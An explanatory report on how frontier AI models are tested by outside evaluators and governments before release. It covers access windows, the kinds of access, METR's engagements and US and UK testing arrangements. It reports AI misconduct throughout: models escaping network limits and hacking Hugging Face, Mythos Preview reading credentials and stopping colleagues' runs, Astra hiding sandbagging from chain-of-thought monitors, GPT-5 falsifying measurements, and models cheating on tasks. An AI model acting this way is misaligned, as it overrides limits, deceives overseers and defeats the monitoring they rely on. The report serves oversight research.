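# Early access to frontier AI models and independent testing before broad deployment

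## What is early access, and who might receive it?

Early access lets outsiders use or inspect an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it to the public. It mostly concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and it ends at broad deployment, when anyone or any paying customer can use the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has let outside organisations test unfinished models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Its competitor Anthropic has similar arrangements. Most recipients so far have been private testing organisations, government institutes and companies that maintain widely used software.

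The practice drew more attention in 2026, when both companies built models that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks, mostly without human help. A developer deciding whether to sell such a model knows more about it than anyone else and stands to earn the most from the sale.

### From checkpoint to public release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through every stage. During training, engineers save versions of a model at intervals, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened control over who could access them. OpenAI also introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a check on conduct that a model must pass before employees may use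 it. Employees then used Astra under restrictions, and later more widely as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software over many steps on its own.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It planned to give the advanced cyber functions to a small group of alpha testers first and to more defenders later, through a programme named Daybreak Blue. The general release began two days afterwards, also in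 stages. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had the model at once and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

Outsiders can get access at any of these points. With a checkpoint, they can look for dangers while the developer still has time to retrain the model, but they are not testing the version that will be released. During internal use, they could see how the developer's own staff and agents work with the model, which requires an evaluator inside the company (an embedded assessment). In a limited release, they have something close to the final product. For Astra, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined the model's reasoning, and OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, to test the model's resistance to manipulation.

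A developer may give partners access to a model without releasing it broadly. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available and would offer it only to partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Two months later, Anthropic offered a newer model in two configurations with different levels of access. It released Fable 5 generally, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted.

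### Why the risk starts before release

A model can do harm before it is released to customers. In July 2026 OpenAI models under internal testing got round the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it occurred. One of the models that played a key role was unreleased. OpenAI has not publicly named it and has since deactivated it, so a test timed to its launch would never have taken place.

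Mythos Preview is a less dramatic case, but a more detailed one. Anthropic was so worried about the model's capabilities that it kept it out of internal coding tools for 24 hours, the first time it had done so, while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. Early versions of the model read login credentials from a computer's memory, published internal technical material on a public web page, and, when a researcher asked for one test run to be stopped, shut down colleagues' runs as well. The 24-hour review had caught none of the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic says such acts are rare and tend to occur in very long working sessions, which testers struggle to simulate, and that a small test group cannot reproduce the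 variety of real use. It judged the risk manageable and the final version much improved. But Anthropic's own systems had been exposed to the model for six weeks before partners received it on 7 April.

Most outside testing is poorly suited to catching this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that third parties have typically tested checkpoints through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model and returns its answers. A tester using an API can learn how the model responds, but can't see whether the developer monitors its own agents or what those agents have permission to access.

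The definition of "internal deployment" is in dispute. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term for the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them, and much of the literature restricts it to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it by task, so a model counts if it does privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This definition seems more useful, because the developer-only definition stops covering a model on the day it is released, even though the model may still be writing the code that trains its successor.

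### Three purposes

The most familiar reason to give outsiders early access is to find dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that exposed safety problems which developers then fixed before release. Early access also lets defenders prepare. If a model can find flaws in browsers and operating systems, the maintainers of that software can use it to find them before attackers have the same tool. OpenAI gave this as an aim in its August statement on Astra. Outsiders can also check developers' claims, such as OpenAI's claim that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

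One grant of access rarely serves all three groups. Someone looking for dangers needs the model early and with its safeguards off. Someone checking the 91.5% figure needs the final version with the safeguards on, because an earlier version might refuse more or less often. A defender needs a capable model and enough weeks to repair the flaws it finds. Defenders report on flaws in their own software and seldom on the model. Anthropic's outside partners reported no serious alignment incidents from their small pilot of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's own staff were seeing dozens. The partners may have had a better version, since nearly all the incidents involved early ones. A long list of partners is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined the model for dangers.

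### Testing, evaluation, audit and attestation

People often use these four words interchangeably, but how useful an outsider's involvement is depends on the differences between them. Astra, a model that OpenAI suspected could carry out cyberattacks, can serve as an example for all four.

OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must build attacks from known software flaws, and Astra scored 100%. The company suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new set of tasks from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

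Evaluation means judging the risk from such trials and from other evidence. OpenAI places a model at Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

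A perfect score on known flaws satisfies neither criterion. Human experts got more informative results by having Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it went from an opened file to running commands on the host computer, and in the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI judged that the evidence as a whole was enough, but someone else could read the same trials and doubt that one browser and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems. This possible disagreement is the reason for keeping evaluation separate from testing.

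An audit checks claims or practices against a stated standard. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even in internal use, and OpenAI says it paused noncompliant workloads until they complied. An outsider would need logs, dates and interviews with staff to audit that statement, because prompting Astra would not show whether OpenAI had paused the workloads.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that it has checked a specific claim, including the scope of the check and the confidence it supports. For example, take the claim that Astra does not attack systems outside its task. OpenAI placed decoy targets in a simulated environment, and GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. An honest attestation would state the checkpoint, the number of trials and that the cyber safeguards were off, and would claim nothing beyond what the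 tests showed. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. UK AISI's contribution to the same card is close to this form, but it appears in OpenAI's document without the institute's own signature. The institute reported that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. It also stated that it had not tested whether the model does evade monitors, that its testing time was limited, and that it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

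Other sources use these terms in different ways. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or a company, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim. In system cards, "evaluation" often means a single test.

### What the outsider can see

With black-box access, a tester can send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the tester examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and its internal computations. Gray-box access is between the two and may include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Ordinary users often cannot see this text.

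Anthropic's own work on Mythos Preview shows the benefit of white-box access. In about 29% of transcripts from their main set of behavioural tests, researchers found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Someone reading only the model's answers could not have counted the cases in which it didn't mention this.

Reading a model's chain of thought is an easier way to see how it reasons. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several outside organisations this access so they could spot sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. This access may be becoming less useful. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all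 of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the result shows that it can hide sandbagging in this way, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

A helpful-only model is a version that developers train to answer every request, including harmful ones. Testers want it because a test score doesn't show whether a model refused a question or didn't know the answer. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90%. The released model's results therefore don't show whether its knowledge exceeds the baseline, and OpenAI cautiously assumed that it does. A helpful-only version would let outside testers measure that knowledge more directly.

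### The candidates, and who chooses among them

| Candidate | Brings | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research | Specialist methods and experience of several developers' models | A right to access, and often stable funding |
| Government institutes, such as UK AISI and CAISI | A public mandate and no stake in sales | Industry salaries, and full insulation from politics |
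| Trusted partners, such as firms that maintain key software | Real systems to defend and knowledge of their weak points | A duty to judge the model or inform the public |
| Commercial auditors | Practice in checking records against a standard | Settled standards for frontier AI, and distance from a client who pays them |
| Academics | Deep subject knowledge and a habit of publishing | Computing power, secure facilities and, under confidentiality terms, freedom to publish |
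| Affected groups, such as patients or workers | Knowledge of how harm reaches people in practice | Technical means, and usually any way in before release |

Giving a model to a tester isn't necessarily safe just because the tester is independent. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system, according to an August 2026 news item on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The model had reached the internet because an independent testing company had misconfigured its environment.

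In a voluntary scheme, the developer holds the model and the records, and it decides which of these candidates sees them, when and in what form. By default, OpenAI offers outside testers models that it intends to release publicly or considers ready for production, and it provides deeper access when it thinks an evaluation needs it. Its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require testers to get its written approval before publishing. It pays most testers, but payment never depends on a particular result.

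Developers have decent reasons for some of this control. A leaked model or published instructions for defeating its safeguards would do real damage, and Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper access, accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential. Developers also let some unwelcome findings through, such as UK AISI's in the Astra card. But their control causes problems even when everyone acts in good faith. Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI said that it had addressed a problem with the model's safeguards and that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity attempt to bypass its cyber restrictions. UK AISI could not properly test that final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

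More time would have solved that problem, but an outsider still wouldn't know about a model, a training run or a bad result that the developer never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. They think it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible to reach the levels of assurance at which an auditor could rule out deception.

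## How have private evaluators tested models before release?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. That month, about seven months before the launch, it began recruiting outside experts to look for the model's weaknesses. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 took part, mostly specialists in fields such as chemistry, law and cybersecurity. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, investigated the more speculative possibility that GPT-4 could keep itself running without people by acquiring money and computing power and copying itself onto new machines.

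ARC had early access to several versions of GPT-4. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and pass work to copies of itself, then tested whether this program could earn money and set up more copies from a rented server. The versions it tested were ineffective at this. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably" not yet capable of it. The caution was justified, because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on tasks like these) and never had the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI's report said that a reliable judgment of the risk would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

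The lack of fine-tuning was a serious gap in the tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes the tests in full and reports that a developer's fine-tuning could make a model significantly better at such tasks, even when the fine-tuning had a different purpose. The GPT-4 test was an informal pilot under a confidentiality agreement, which METR does not regard as an audit, and OpenAI had not formally promised that the findings would affect the launch.

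### One engagement from start to finish

The best-documented recent case is METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. Like all voluntary testing, it depended on the developer's invitation. OpenAI looks for organisations with expertise in a capability it is worried about, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement before receiving confidential information. METR declines the payment OpenAI offers and accepts only model access and free usage.

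METR's log of what followed covers less than two weeks:

- **4 November:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **5 November:** It gained access to the model's reasoning text and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and the company.
- **7 November:** A second checkpoint arrived.
- **10 November:** OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- **11 November:** METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one.
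- **12 November:** METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR published its report on 19 November. It collected the report's results after the bug warning, except those it labels as coming from the early checkpoint, so it had a week at most to gather its main evidence.

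METR's central measurement was a "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by its estimate of how long a skilled person needs for the task. It has the model attempt 170 software tasks and fits a logistic curve to the success rate against task length. The time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's had been 2 hours 17 minutes.

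The evaluators then checked whether the estimate could be misleading. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Staff read those runs, confirmed cheating in 14, and counted the 14 as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 48 minutes. METR also examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose, though it called this evidence weak. It concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement, and that OpenAI's models were unlikely to automate AI research or survive independently within the next six months if existing trends held.

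Part of that conclusion depended on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and did not verify. The questions METR sent on 5 November were a version of the "assurance checklist" that it had introduced with GPT-5 and described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI replied, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any internal tools known to improve performance drastically. Asking was still better than not asking, since a false answer in writing is harder to excuse than silence, but those parts of the assessment depend on the answers being true.

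METR says that OpenAI's review before publication changed none of METR's conclusions. After the equivalent review for GPT-5, Sato, a METR researcher, listed what METR had removed: details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Finally, OpenAI summarises the evaluation in the system card. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, reports that OpenAI lets evaluators check the facts in this summary but has the final say over what the card includes.

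### OpenAI's three forms of assessment

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an independent evaluation, in which outsiders apply their own methods to a model. OpenAI also uses methodology reviews and what it calls subject-matter expert probing.

Several organisations independently evaluated GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, ran each of its tests ten times. According to OpenAI's system card, the main GPT-5 reasoning model scored 41.4% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 42.0% for OpenAI's earlier o3 and 22.6% for human experts. The model refused every prompt on longer tasks, so SecureBio could measure its ability on them only with a helpful-only version. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave GPT-5 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and the company concluded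 that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reported that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3 but would still, for instance, submit falsified measurements to auditors.

OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. To test whether a malicious group could make the models far more dangerous, OpenAI fine-tuned them itself and checked whether they reached its High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so over several weeks OpenAI showed reviewers its methods and results and asked for recommendations. Some of these changed the final experiment. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest, which is more than most developers disclose about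 their use of outside advice.

In expert probing, specialists use the model on problems they know well and answer a structured survey. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biologists took a helpful-only model through scenarios they devised and scored how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. Experts can notice practical errors that a fixed test would miss, but their scores for novices were estimates, because the exercise did not observe novices using the model.

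The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, sorts the same activities by purpose. "Robustness" work uses different methods from the developer's and includes independent evaluations and attempts to break safeguards. "Supplementation" adds expertise that the developer lacks, which is roughly what expert probing does. "Confirmation" checks the developer's own work. It includes methodology review, replication (outsiders rerun the developer's tests) and holistic review (outsiders examine whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion about safety). OpenAI's scheme doesn't name the last two.

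Replication is the more obvious omission, because reviewing a test's methodology cannot reveal mistakes made in running it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that limit but warns that replication takes a lot of time and computing power and may expose company secrets. Holistic reviews do happen. For example, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and METR (2026) published a review of the report's argument. But the review appeared five weeks after the model's release, so it could not serve as a pre-release test.

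### How long evaluators have had

Most developers don't say how long outside testers had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the fullest collection of the available figures. Miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. The entry for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max matches METR's log. The table below combines this collection with the Future of Life Institute's company survey from late 2025 and evaluators' own reports. It includes government institutes for comparison. It also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR (2026) described its access to that model in detail without saying how long it lasted.

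| Model | Evaluator | Length of access | Version tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Report by METR |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Pre-release | Preliminary report by METR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed groups | Longest: over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Preview, safety filters off | Google's own summary |
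| Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed groups | Longest: over 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | None listed in the survey |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of testing | Early checkpoint at first | Time horizon of 2 h 17 min; catastrophic risk unlikely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Under a week each | Early snapshots | Anthropic's summary |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Two checkpoints, the second final | Time horizon of 2 h 42 min; low risk |
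| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one-week window | Pre-release | Account in the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated; first checkpoint 12 days before launch | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one-week window | Pre-release | Account in the system card |
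| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints | Account in the system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | No reliable time horizon |

Some of these figures are uncertain. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks. The two agree if OpenAI was counting working days. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July, four weeks before its release, but it is unclear whether the access lasted until launch. As miclchen warns, an evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch may not have seven days to test it.

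The survey's entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with their system cards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, which fits METR's account. It also said that outsiders had both early checkpoints and launch candidates. The system card supports at least the claim about early checkpoints, because it dates the versions that SecureBio tested to 13 and 26 July. The later version was the helpful-only model, so SecureBio had at most 12 days with it before the launch on 7 August, less than the longest access OpenAI reported. For Anthropic, the survey and the system card both show that UK AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September, a week before release.

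The two longest windows in the table are the hardest to check. Google's technical report describes outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro but doesn't name the testers, and the survey cites only xAI's own answers for Grok 4. I would not use the table to estimate an industry average, because many other models had outside tests of undisclosed length, which may have been shorter or longer. Developers have little reason to disclose a two-day window, but some long, uneventful engagements probably also went unreported because nobody thought the dates were interesting.

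### Differences between developers

OpenAI disclosed the most outside testing in the survey. It named nine organisations for GPT-5, including two government bodies and Microsoft, its largest investor. Anthropic named two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce on the snapshots and the final version. Google paid its unnamed testers and let them choose their methods, but its own staff rated the severity of their findings and wrote the reports, so an outsider can't tell whether the testers would have agreed with the ratings.

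Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that GLM-4.6 was tested by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a government ministry. In its survey response, Z.ai said it offered a helpful-only or base model with unlimited queries and allows evaluators to publish after release without its approval. These reported terms are more generous than OpenAI's, but the survey doesn't include the length of access or any findings.

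The survey lists outside testing as "Not Mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. That does not prove there was none, and Meta has worked with METR on a pilot risk assessment. METR has also evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. Outsiders can do this whenever a developer publishes a model's weights, but by then anyone else can use the model too.

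Companies also differ in when external testing ends. OpenAI said that external tests of GPT-5 ended after it had deployed the model broadly among its own staff. xAI and Z.ai said that external tests of their models ended before broad internal deployment. If so, they guarded better than OpenAI against harm during internal use, a danger that Mythos Preview later illustrated, but neither company has published the dates needed to verify this.

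In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi found a stark contrast between Google's brief account of its Gemini 3 Pro tests and Anthropic's 150-page card for Claude Opus 4.5. He also complained that both companies described tests they had learned from but withheld the results.

### Complaints about short testing, and what has changed

In 2025, evaluators began to mention time pressure in their published work. METR wrote that it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had "only three weeks" for o3 and o4-mini. Stein and colleagues, whom miclchen quotes, reported that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a study of how developers report chemical and biological tests, mentioned "significant time constraints" as a known feature of pre-release testing.

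Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged that the evaluators had worked at "fairly short notice" and with a "very rapid turnaround". In its fullest public statement on outside testing, from November 2025, OpenAI explained its terms on confidentiality, security and pay but did not promise a minimum testing period. When it released GPT-5.6 generally in 2026, OpenAI said the model had gone through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", with human attackers and large-scale automated tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had first offered a limited preview to trusted partners at the US government's request. A preview gives outsiders more time before general release, but the company's claim doesn't show how much of the evaluation period any independent evaluator had.

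Disclosed testing periods have not grown longer. About four months after the hurried tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was probably more useful to readers than a hurried verdict. The software vendor MindStudio says Apollo had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but this figure is second-hand and warrants some caution.

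Access has become deeper, at least for METR. In 2023, ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought and information about incidents inside OpenAI. METR does not list fine-tuning among the access it received.

METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical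 threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

A longer window might have helped METR write tasks that are harder to cheat on, but it would not have addressed METR's other concern, that further training could teach models to hide misconduct from OpenAI's monitoring instead of avoiding misconduct. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't check for this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. In keeping with that view, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two recent METR risk assessments, one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October, that are broader and cover periods of a developer's work instead of a single launch.

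## Should governments test models first?

Government institutes began with the same weakness as private evaluators, since they could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. At the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of models, and Britain founded its institute the same year, but neither step required companies to give access. Access is still voluntary in Britain and the United States. Since June 2026, however, the US government has asked to see the most capable models before a developer's trusted partners do, and in September it reportedly asked to see them before Britain does.

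### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

Britain tested an unreleased model before the United States did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Anthropic worked with the British institute to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. The two countries had agreed that April to develop safety tests together.

The first American agreements followed on 29 August 2024, when the institute that later became CAISI signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and work with its British counterpart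 to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

President Trump rescinded the Biden-era order behind this work in January 2025, but the institute continued under a new name, with more emphasis on national security. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities.

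NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use information that a company's own staff may not be allowed to see. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

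By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. This early access is an advantage over testing timed to a launch. However, NIST's announcement mentions neither a minimum period of access nor a duty to publish results.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

A month later, on 2 June, Trump signed an order that gave the security agencies the central role in a separate testing process. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that the unsigned draft had allowed 90 days for government review. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30. Its third section sets out the process:

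1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in consultation with other officials, develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gave them 60 days, until 1 August.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
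3. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.
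5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who then receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. It sets no pass mark and doesn't require a written finding. It also states that the relevant section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

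The order places the window before trusted partners get access, so the public release could come considerably later than the 30 days that news reports often describe. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be acting within the order. The full 30 days would be about four times as long as the one-week window CAISI had for Claude Opus 4.6.

The process covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to top-tier models from US developers and exempt cheaper AI software. The Congressional Research Service warns of other gaps if major developers decline to take part,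 the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

The administration finished the framework by early August and invited companies to a meeting about it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration did not publish the framework. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say whether they had participated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". The public therefore knows that a review took place, but not what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

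There is also some doubt about how voluntary the process is. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that while officials were still writing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The order's promise of no mandatory licensing applies only to its section on testing, and the government evidently has other ways to pressure companies.

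### What British testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most informative results of any government tester on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026. AISI first gave the model capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles that each test a single skill. It reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

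A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so the institute also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long operation. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder reported that the testers allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

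The institute later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. The table combines both rounds of testing.

| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | The Last Ones, average steps | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 of 32 | None |
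| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not stated | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | Not stated | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The average number of steps is also useful because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

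These numbers do not measure how likely Mythos Preview is to break into a real company. The AI Security Institute describes the simulated networks as small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. A company with staff watching for intruders would be harder to attack. But performance was still improving when the model reached the token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get better results.

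The second round also showed that a model's capabilities can change substantially without a new name or release, so a government that tests one checkpoint in April may have an outdated estimate of those capabilities by the time more people can use the model.

UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The institute's contribution to OpenAI's system card covered Astra's potential to evade monitoring and was more qualitative than its work on Mythos Preview. It is a reason to test the monitors further, but not evidence that they fail.

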